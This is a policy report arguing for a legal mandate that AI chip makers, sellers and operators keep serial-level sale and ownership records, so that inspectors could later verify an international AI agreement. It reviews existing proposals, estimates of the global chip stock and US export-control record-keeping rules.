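# Requiring Companies to Keep AI Chip Sale and Ownership Records for Later Verification

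## Why a future AI agreement would need old chip records

A chip record-keeping mandate is a proposed kind of law that would require companies that make, sell or operate AI chips to record where each chip went and keep those records for years, so that inspectors could later check what states claim under an international agreement on AI. No such agreement exists, but several groups have drafted one, usually to prevent a catastrophe from highly capable AI systems. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight sets of proposals in this field and noted that the agreements rely largely on controlling hardware. Chips are physical objects made in very few factories, and somebody has to pay for them, while software is easy to copy and leaves little trace.

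### From the designer to the data center

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models in data centers. Examples include Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). The term excludes gaming graphics cards, although some AI practitioners use them. Because AI chips differ greatly in speed, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that studies trends in AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU is worth about 2.3 H100s by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

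The companies whose names are on the chips have them made by foundries, which are factories that make chips to other firms' designs. One foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory, which only three firms make. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring production is feasible because so few firms are involved up to this point.

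Chips pass through different companies after they leave the factory. Google buys its finished TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Nvidia's supply chain is longer. According to Epoch AI, firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of the servers that contain Nvidia chips, typically with eight H100s to a server or, in the newer Blackwell generation, 72 chips to a rack. The servers may then pass through distributors and resellers before they reach the buyer, which may be one of the "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), a smaller cloud company, a government-backed project, a research laboratory or an ordinary business. The buyer is not necessarily the user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and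 rent the rest from cloud companies.

Four or five companies may handle a chip before it is used, and each may know only its own supplier and customer. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which can be a server assembler, so an inspector could not learn from Nvidia's sales ledger alone which data center the chip ended up in. The inspector would need a chain of custody, an unbroken sequence of records from manufacture onward, and one missing record along the way can break it.

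### The first declaration

A state that joins an agreement would begin with a baseline declaration of the chips it holds and where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, most existing chips would come under supervision this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar sequence, in which inspectors first locate the chips, through self-reports and site visits or by watching the factories, and then keep them under observation, for instance with cameras. Errors in the first count carry over into all later monitoring. If a state leaves 50,000 chips off its list, the cameras at the declared sites could work perfectly for a decade without revealing them.

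Inspectors can fairly easily confirm that a state's declared chips exist by going to the listed sites and counting them. But this doesn't reveal chips at sites the state did not list. For those, inspectors have to either search or calculate how many there are.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite images reliably expose facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because the cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. Detection is much less likely below that size. A facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and one of 100 fits in a shipping container. The image classifier behind the 10-megawatt figure missed all four of the smaller facilities in its sample, although four is a very small number and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better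 than open researchers. But these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facilities. If a state were hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Inspectors can calculate how many chips a country should have by subtracting recorded exports and scrapped chips from recorded deliveries. In a hypothetical case, vendors' records list a million chips delivered to buyers in a country over five years, and other records show that 60,000 were exported or scrapped. The country should have 940,000 chips but declares 850,000. The difference of 90,000 is the unaccounted stock, which the state now has to explain. It may have a good explanation, such as a warehouse fire or a badly recorded sale. Inspectors can find this discrepancy without locating a single building, and if the records identify chips individually, they also know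 which 90,000 to ask about.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers for similar reasons. Secret data centers may be hard to detect, the chip supply chain is narrow, and chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. They add that advances in distributed training will let many data centers work as one, which weakens any method that can find only large ones.

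The subtraction is only as accurate as the delivery records, and records made before an agreement are more credible than those made after. Once the terms are known, a state and its companies know which total would suit them. A seller who recorded a delivery in 2026 to get paid had no such total in mind. The buyer, perhaps in another country, may also hold a matching record, in which case a state that later wanted to shrink the total would have to alter both.

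Old records can be false too. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China, so smugglers already have a motive to falsify paperwork. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This gap doesn't prove smuggling, but nobody could have noticed it from the Malaysian figures alone. Records made before an agreement are still probably less likely than later ones to have been falsified to evade it, and they are most trustworthy where two parties with different interests recorded the same transaction.

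### What is known about today's stock

The best public count of AI chips is an estimate by Epoch AI, which Koopmanschap and Barten use to work out how many chips could be hidden. They put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owning company. They attribute about 1.12 million of the rest to China and about 3.36 million to other owners, including both smaller known companies and unknown ones.

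These figures need two corrections, the first of which is to the unit. The paper writes of "chips", but the numbers match Epoch's totals in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which gives the same 20 million. An inspector would count physical chips, and that number is different. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the roughly 800,000 TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s. A declaration or sales record in H100-equivalents would therefore be no use to an inspector counting chips in a rack.

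The second correction is to the word "traced", because Epoch estimated how many chips each company had and did not follow any chips. For Nvidia's chips, it divided the company's revenue by estimated prices and allocated the result among buyers, according to Epoch AI's methodology. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch took analysts' published guesses at how that half splits and adjusted them where a company's capital spending suggested a different share. This method is sensible for studying the industry, but it produces only a total for each company, without the chips' serial numbers or addresses.

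The errors are correspondingly large, and most of the uncertainty ranges in the sales data span a factor of about two. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same data to estimate how many chips could be hidden. They reason that much of the untraced remainder is probably traceable with more work, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI's correction was about as large as that bound. The reasoning also assumes that the known owners are not hiding chips, which is a strong assumption when the party under suspicion is a state with large companies of its own.

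The 20 million figure is for the end of 2025 and is well out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that rate, the chips sold in any one year have more computing power than all earlier chips combined.

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of total AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch's newer work on customs records suggests that 72% of computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The two percentages are similar only by coincidence, because they measure ownership and location respectively, and American hyperscalers commonly build abroad. Data on exact locations is much scarcer. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch's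 July 2026 survey covered more than 60 large sites, some still under construction, with capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

China shows how far the answers can drift apart when the question is loose:

- Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total, leaving out smuggled chips, in Epoch AI's April estimate.
- About 10% of computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, in the customs-based estimate.
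- China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. This adds smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese users reach remotely through the cloud.

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions (who owns a chip, where it sits, who uses it), and some comes from ignorance, especially about smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. A baseline declaration would have to settle these questions for each chip, which public data cannot do. Companies along the supply chain could provide much of the missing information if they recorded it and still have the records.

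### Keeping records, reporting them, and checking where a chip is

Discussions of "chip tracking" often conflate three different duties, and following one chip helps to separate them. In 2026 a server maker buys an H100, builds it into a server with seven others, and sells the server to a distributor, which sells it to a cloud company in Ohio. In 2028 the cloud company sells the server to a firm in Brazil.

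Under a retention mandate, each of these companies records the chip's serial number, the date and the other party to the sale, and keeps this serial-level record for a set number of years. An invoice that lists only "40 servers" would not be enough. Nobody outside the company needs to see the record until an authorized inspector asks for it, perhaps years later.

A chip registry requires more than keeping records. For example, a cloud company would have to report to a central database in 2026 that it owns a chip and keeps it in Ohio, and someone would have to update the entry after the chip is sold to Brazil. An official could look up the chip on any day and see whatever the owner last reported.

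Location verification means checking where the chip is now. An inspector can visit and read the serial number. The check can also be done remotely, by having the chip exchange signals with servers in known places, because the response times limit how far away it can be. Scher and Thiergart note that inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access, whereas the remote method probably needs better security on the chip, because anyone who extracted its private key could fake its location. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, assesses such methods as a tool against smuggling. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, proposed that the US government require chip owners abroad to prove periodically that their chips are not in China.

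Now suppose the Brazilian firm quietly ships the server to a third country in 2029. The retained records would lead an inspector only as far as the Brazilian firm, the last documented holder, and the registry would still list the old address. Only a location check would expose the move, but inspectors can check only chips they already know about. If the H100 had instead gone from the distributor straight to a secret site in 2026, without ever being enrolled in any tracking system, no inspector would know to check it. The server maker's old sales record might then be the only evidence that the chip existed.

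The duties also differ in when they can begin. A registry or location checks can start on the day an agreement takes effect, but nobody in 2031 can write an honest record of a 2026 sale except from papers that survived. Yet seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, and their list of policies has no separate category for a duty simply to keep records.

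## Proposals to require chip records, and the case for starting now

Six proposals published from 2023 to 2025 would require companies or states to document who holds AI chips. All six involve reporting the information to a government or an international body. None would only require keeping records, although companies would have to record most of the information before they could report it.

### What the proposals would require

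Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an international directory listing the owner of every AI chip. It is part of a larger scheme for detecting secret training of very large models, in which inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory and examine logs of what each one had computed. A random sample is of little use if the directory is incomplete, so tracking would start at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips, and a consortium of governments would monitor their output. If wafers or unfinished chips later went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. This rule needs a record of every handover, since otherwise two companies could each say the other had the chips last. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its identifier to that owner. Data-center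 operators would report resales and submit to occasional inspections, while individuals who buy a few chips could be exempt.

Baker (2023) put the duty on states instead. An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a hypothetical treaty under which each state would give an international organization the locations, specifications and unique identifiers of its advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, and keep the list up to date. The state would also have to keep data-center chips in factories, data centers, storage sites and disposal facilities, except during time-limited transit between them. Finding one anywhere else would show a violation, whatever its owner's explanation. Baker calls the treaty "not a policy suggestion" and uses it to show that inspectors could check a state's account of its chips with methods adapted from nuclear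 arms control. A state could make such a declaration only if the companies on its territory gave it the data.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes an international registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would themselves record each transfer in a ledger. Auditors could use it to find out where chips had gone astray and who was liable. The registry is one of several illustrative options in the paper, and its authors disagree about which are desirable. They want governments to settle some questions before committing to it, such as how corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse the data and how far small owners could be exempt. But they point out that governments already track many transactions. American businesses, for example, must file a form when they receive more than $10,000 in cash.

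Two months later Cheng (2024), in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, developed a national version for the research group Convergence Analysis. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, would make manufacturers register high-end AI chips and require reports when the chips changed hands. Cheng expected registration to be simple because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so BIS would deal with only two or three companies. That expectation has aged badly because it left out firms that design chips for their own data centers and mostly sell access to the chips rather than the chips themselves. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs. Cheng thought transfers abroad would be much harder to track, since the United States has no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them.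 BIS could threaten to cut off companies that refused, but Cheng expected allies to object.

Scher and Thiergart are less specific about who would record what, but the most explicit about timing. They asked which verification methods governments could introduce quickly once they wanted to, and which need years of preparation. Their list of six methods that must start early includes tracking existing chips and tracking the chip supply chain. They want governments to begin tracking chips at home and abroad, and to make large computing providers report the locations of their data centers to national regulators. Tracking matters most for existing chips, because they have no secure built-in way to verify their location. As an example of a useful step, they suggested following the resale of H100s closely throughout 2025. That year is over, and unless someone tracked those sales, the only evidence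 of them is whatever the buyers and sellers happened to keep.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, because it proposes a system that could halt any training run above a set size. Chipmakers would report their production volumes, specifications and sales to a global registry. A chain-of-custody database would follow individual chips from the factory onward, recording their serial numbers, ownership history, declared use and every transfer between organizations or across borders. Customs officers would seize undeclared chips, and owners who stayed outside the system might lose access to firmware updates. The paper's nearest equivalent to a plain retention duty applies to cloud companies that rent out chips, which would have to verify the identity of their large customers and keep those records for regulators to inspect.

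Naci Cankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* comes closer to proposing retention alone. It asks TSMC to publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of its list of chip identifiers, so that others could detect any later change to the list. The list would stay private, and nobody would have to report an owner or an address. But this is a voluntary request to one company, and it covers only the chips' manufacture.

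A retention mandate would require companies to keep records, as the six proposals do, but would postpone the reporting. This would avoid some of the dangers that Sastry and colleagues raise, since officials cannot easily misuse a database they do not have. If governments later agreed on a registry, they could use the companies' files to cover the years before it existed.

### Why records would have to start before an agreement

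The case for a mandate now depends on how easily old sales records disappear.

Companies generally keep records for as long as the law or their business requires, then have reason to delete them to reduce storage costs and legal risk. US export rules generally require exporters to keep records for five years. A company that exported an H100 in early 2023 could therefore be free to destroy the paperwork in early 2028, before an agreement signed in 2030 could require the company to keep it.

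Records can also be lost when firms close. TSMC and Nvidia will probably still exist in 2031, but the future of a small distributor or cloud startup is less certain, and its files may disappear if it goes bankrupt. Smugglers also set up companies that they intend to abandon. Cankaya cites a network that US authorities shut down in December 2025, which had used shell companies and falsified shipping documents to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. A retention mandate would not stop a shell company from falsifying its records, but it could still help if the shell's supplier also had to keep a record of the sale. This is a good reason to require both the seller and the buyer to keep records of every transfer.

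Chips can still work after their first owners no longer want them, and each resale is another point at which the ownership record can be lost. The sale from Nvidia to a server maker is probably the best-documented event in a chip's life, because both are large companies with auditors. When a broker resells the server five years later, the paperwork may be an invoice for a pallet of used equipment. Shavit's directory would therefore need an update at every resale.

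The last step in the argument is that a later law cannot recreate records that nobody kept. This is truer of serial numbers than of totals, which survive in company accounts, customs statistics and reports to investors. Without a record-keeping requirement, inspectors in 2031 could probably still estimate how many chips a large country bought in 2026 to within a factor of about two, but they could not identify the individual chips.

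A government could also order a census when it joins an agreement, requiring every owner to report the serial numbers on its hardware. That would identify every chip except those whose owners are hiding them, which are the chips inspectors most need records for.

Baker's history of nuclear inspections gives another reason to start early. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system for AI now, with legal powers that governments can extend quickly if they later want to. Starting early would also expose practical failures, such as serial numbers mistyped by a distributor or a database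 lost in a merger, before anything important depends on the records.

The earlier nuclear nonproliferation system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Chip records could create the same false confidence if governments treated them as a complete count of chips.

All of this assumes that somebody eventually uses the records. If no AI agreement is reached, the main remaining benefit would be better enforcement of export controls, which Cheng considered a major reason for registration anyway.

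### Do vendors keep the records anyway?

Even without a legal requirement, chip vendors need to record serial numbers to honor warranties, trace manufacturing defects and support customers. If they keep this data indefinitely, a legal duty to do so would add little except paperwork.

For manufacturing records, the objection is probably right. According to Cankaya, factories commonly burn an identifier into each chip during testing, under an industry standard from 2013. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on that wafer, which helps the factory track faults. Sastry and colleagues had treated how to identify chips cheaply as an open question, and these identifiers may be much of the answer. Despite the post's confident title, Cankaya infers from normal industry practice, not from any statement by TSMC, that the company has such an archive.

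Even a perfect factory record would not show who ended up with the chip. TSMC wrote in its annual report that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses products that contain its chips, according to Evertiq's *No foolproof method to keep AI chips away from China, TSMC warns* (2025). TSMC can also be wrong about its own customers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions the allegation that the Chinese technology company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, TSMC's sales records for those chips could be complete and still list the wrong buyer.

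Much less is public about what records server makers, distributors and resellers keep, or for how long. A warranty gives a vendor a reason to link a serial number to a customer, but only until the warranty expires. Smugglers are also unlikely to send chips back for repair, so warranty and support records are likely to be least complete for the chips that inspectors would most like to trace.

If TSMC and Nvidia already record chips by serial number, a mandate could cost them little. The law would only have to forbid them to delete the data, which they could otherwise do whenever they changed software or came under pressure from a government. Requirements to start keeping records would matter mostly for companies further down the supply chain.

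### Will today's chips still matter in 2030?

The other objection is that the stock of chips is growing so fast that the old ones will soon be a rounding error. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and nobody retires a chip. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 it doubles four times, which makes it 2⁴ = 16 times as large. The chips that existed at the start are then one sixteenth of the total, or about 6%. If the stock instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of new capacity by Epoch AI's count, they would be one part in 39, or under 3%. Retirements would shrink the share further, by an amount that depends on how long chips last. (By number of chips the share would be larger, because newer chips are faster.)

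This is a fair argument against spending a lot of money to reconstruct the history of chips already sold, but it doesn't justify delaying a mandate. If total computing power doubles every year, a mandate that begins at the end of 2026 misses 6% of the computing power that exists at the end of 2030. One that begins two years later misses 25%, and one that begins three years later misses half. Shavit similarly argues that security features built into chips will cover more chips the sooner they are introduced.

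If the world's AI computing power doubled yearly from Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents, it would reach 40 million at the end of 2026. Losing track of only 1% of that would leave 400,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists the use of older chips among the ways to evade monitoring of customs data, since a chip already in the country does not have to cross a border again.

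Old chips also become more useful as software improves, because models need less computation to reach a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed many AI tests on a single scale to compare models from different years, and estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would improve about 1,300-fold (6⁴ = 1,296) in four years. A training run that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents for three months at the end of 2026 would need only about 77 for three months at the end of 2030, few enough to fit in a shipping container.

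The result is very sensitive to the annual rate, because the calculation raises it to the fourth power. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and Scher and Thiergart use threefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.22-fold. That estimate is based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of PhD-level science questions, after subtracting the effect of better hardware. Its 90% interval runs from 1.54 to 6.75, which compounds over four years to between about 6-fold and 2,100-fold.

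| Annual gain in efficiency | Gain over four years | H100-equivalents needed in 2030 for a run that took 100,000 in 2026 | What 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents in 2030 would match in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 16 | 6,250 | 1.6 million |
| 3-fold (Scher and Thiergart) | 81 | about 1,200 | 8.1 million |
| 3.22-fold (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | about 108 | about 930 | about 11 million |
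| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | about 1,300 | about 77 | about 130 million |

The last column is probably more relevant to an agreement. By 2030 a state may have little reason to hide chips to train a 2026-level model, since it could probably download one at least as good, but it might hide them to train a model far beyond what the agreement allows. The largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out would hold 100,000 H100-equivalents. At threefold progress, that site would match about a fifth of the world's total computing power at the end of 2026, and at sixfold progress it would match more than three times that total.

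These figures assume that progress continues at a steady rate, but past progress has been uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Without another such change, progress over four years could fall well short of the trend. It could also exceed the trend if AI systems take over much of the research, a possibility that Scher and Thiergart raise.

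The extrapolation also assumes that small projects benefit as much from algorithmic progress as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that for training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of progress might have improved efficiency only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. The hidden projects would be much larger than that, which makes the problem less serious. A single H100 can perform 10¹⁶ operations in roughly ten seconds, and 77 of them running for three months would perform tens of millions of times as many. The 77-chip figure is still probably too low, because smaller projects may benefit less, but it's hard to say by how much. The estimate for a site of 100,000 chips is less affected.

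The hidden project would also need to know the new methods, and they would have to run well on old hardware. If an agreement slowed AI research or kept its results secret, methods could improve more slowly overall, and the hidden project could use less of that improvement.

How much the old chips matter depends on the limit the agreement sets. Scher and Thiergart note that whoever has the most computing power can usually apply the same improvements on a larger scale and stay ahead. If an agreement covers only the most capable systems of its day, untracked chips that make up a few percent of the world's computing power may not be worth finding. If it sets a fixed ceiling on capability, an untracked H100 from 2026 becomes a bigger problem every year that it still works.

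## What the law already requires companies to record

The United States already requires companies to keep records on AI chips, but mainly for chips that leave the country. The requirement is in Part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. As of June 2026, Part 762 did not require companies to record a chip's serial number.

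### The five-year rule for exports

Part 762 applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in an export, including agents such as freight forwarders, and to anyone abroad whom another section of the EAR requires to keep records. It covers the export and whatever the company knows happened next, such as a reexport to another country, a transfer to a new owner or new use within the same foreign country, or a diversion to somewhere the chip was not supposed to go.

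The company must keep its contracts, correspondence, notes, account books, financial records and anything else that pertains to the transaction, but only if it "made or obtained" them. Suppose an exporter ships 40 servers, each with eight H100s, and the invoice lists "40 servers". If nobody recorded the 320 serial numbers, the exporter complies in full by keeping the invoice. If a warehouse worker scanned them, the resulting file probably counts as a record of the transaction, and the company has to keep it. Whether an inspector can later identify the chips therefore depends on each company's warehouse practices.

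BIS has stricter record-keeping rules for guns. For many types of exported firearm, every party to the export that creates or receives a record of the serial number, make, model and caliber must keep it. They must also keep warranty certificates for these guns when the address is abroad, while other exporters can discard warranty certificates. For an AI server, the certificate may be one of the few documents that link a serial number to a customer.

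An older rule for Libya covers more of what happens to an item after delivery. Companies that send certain controlled goods there under a Treasury Department license must record when and how they shipped them, where in Libya the goods will be used, and who else may get temporary access. They must also record when the user consumed or destroyed the goods or sent them out of the country. The rule doesn't require serial numbers. Together, though, the firearms and Libya rules already require most of what an inspector would want to know about a chip, so a chip rule would be a modest extension of what BIS already does.

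Companies must keep these records for five years from the latest of three events: the export, any later reexport, transfer or diversion that the company knows of, or the end of the transaction. If the Ohio cloud company sells an H100 server to a firm in Brazil in 2028, it must keep its records until 2033. The deadline moves to 2034 only if the company learns that the Brazilian firm shipped the server to a third country in 2029. A company can therefore discard its records sooner when it doesn't know about a diversion, although secretly diverted chips are the ones inspectors would most like to trace.

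If BIS or any other government agency has asked for particular records, even informally, a company needs the agency's written permission to destroy them, even after the five years are up. Such a request looks like the quickest way to save the records of the earliest H100 exports before their five years run out. BIS would need no new law or regulation to ask Nvidia, the server makers and the large distributors for their records of AI chip exports. The request would protect only records that still exist, and a company might object that asking for all of them is too vague, because the rule refers to a request for "a certain record or records".

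BIS can inspect the records free of charge and can subpoena companies in the United States that refuse. Finding the right record may be harder. A company that stores its records as digital images must be able to look up a transaction by party name, country or document reference number, but only one of these is required. Part 762 does not require it to search by serial number, so an inspector who found an unexplained H100 might have to guess who sold it before asking for the records.

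### Inventories and export filings

Sales records show where a chip went, but not whether it is still there. An inspector checking that would want the data center's inventory log, a running list of the equipment on site. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that Part 762 does not list inventory logs among its records. They also note that inspectors can confirm a site's chips only with some record of which chips should be there.

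BIS can also compare what inspectors find with other data. Before a shipment leaves the country, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file the details in the government's Automated Export System, where BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can see them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these filings and the license applications give quantities and end users, but they describe cumulative shipments, not current stock. If a data center in Malaysia received four shipments of 2,000 chips and then sold 3,000 of them, the filings would still add up to 8,000. The government already holds these records, so an exporter's bankruptcy won't destroy them as it could the company's own files. Avellar and Grunewald still rate tracing chips through export documents as having low effectiveness, since companies can forge papers and hide behind complicated ownership structures.

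One small program, the Data Center Validated End User program, requires inventory logs. BIS created it in October 2024 so that trusted data centers abroad could receive AI chips without a separate license for each delivery. It is open to operators in countries that would otherwise need a license, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China. Under the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the application normally includes a list of current and potential customers and a description of the site's security. The operator's own government has to give assurances to the US government, and the operator has to agree to on-site reviews by American officials.

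After approval, the operator reports to BIS every January and July. Each report must give its current inventory of items received under the program, when they arrived, who received them, how it is using the computing power and who its customers are. The operator cannot transfer the chips to another company in the same country, and it needs separate permission to send them abroad. Companies that reexport chips to an approved data center also report twice a year, giving the quantity, value and destination. If BIS later drops the license requirement for some of these chips, it can still review the records of earlier shipments. Any retention mandate should probably copy this provision, because the performance thresholds in chip rules change often.

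These are the closest existing US requirements to the records an AI agreement would need, but they have two weaknesses. The regulation requires "a record of current inventory" but does not specify that the record must include serial numbers, although BIS can attach its own conditions to each approval. The program is also small; BIS expected only ten applications under the rule. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend the inventory requirement to other data centers that receive American chips.

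### Chip rules since January 2025

The most ambitious recent rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect in practice. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, in its last week in office. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That same month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. The June 2026 text of Part 762 still referred to records for license exceptions that the rule had created. This history is a good argument for putting a retention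 mandate in a statute, because a mandate has to last into the 2030s to be useful and the new administration abandoned this regulation within four months.

A second rule from the same week has lasted longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies to foundries and firms that package chips. According to Morrison Foerster, these companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and they have fewer ways to rebut that presumption if BIS has not approved or authorized the chip's designer. Part 762 requires companies to keep the form used to vet designers. These forms could help inspectors in a case like Huawei's alleged use of front companies to buy from TSMC, but they would contain information about the customer, not about individual chips.

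In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing license applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must therefore tell BIS how many units it has shipped to American customers for domestic use.

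Export rules do not usually ask about domestic sales, so this requirement is a useful precedent. But BIS asks only for a total, and the exporter gains by overstating it because higher domestic sales allow more exports. BIS says it will routinely check the relevant parts of these certifications, and a list of serial numbers would make that easier. The rule's other safeguards don't provide one. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, but it may test a sample from each batch rather than every chip. The exporter must also list any remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or who have parent companies there, but this list identifies customers rather than individual chips.

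The newest rule deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, narrows that exemption. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

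"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit can apply to several linked data centers combined. It also applies when a data center starts supplying such customers only after it has received its chips. An operator can't know whether it is below the limit without knowing who owns its customers and how much computing power they use. The rule will therefore probably lead operators to keep many new records, even where it does not expressly require them. Those records will mostly be about users, and might not include a chip that the operator moved to another building.

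The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. BIS will therefore receive reports on an American hyperscaler's new data center in Malaysia but not on an identical one in Ohio. BIS is taking comments on the interim rule until January 19, 2027, so the reporting terms may change.

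### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would go further than any of these rules by requiring a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a version of it to a larger House bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. According to The Washington Sun, Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for its annual defense bill on December 3.

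The amendment would give the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The listed options include remote location checks and periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. Another option is for an American company that keeps continuous control of its chips to attest regularly that they are all accounted for. If Commerce accepted audits, inventories or attestations, companies could comply by counting their chips and documenting the result. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any physical change to the hardware for location checks.

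The amendment would also let Commerce keep a registry of exported chips, showing each one's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding them. But Commerce "may" keep this record and is not required to, so the registry could stay empty if the department lacked the staff or interest. The amendment also sets no retention period. That would be a problem if Commerce overwrote a chip's entry each time it moved, because later inspectors would need its past locations as well as its latest one.

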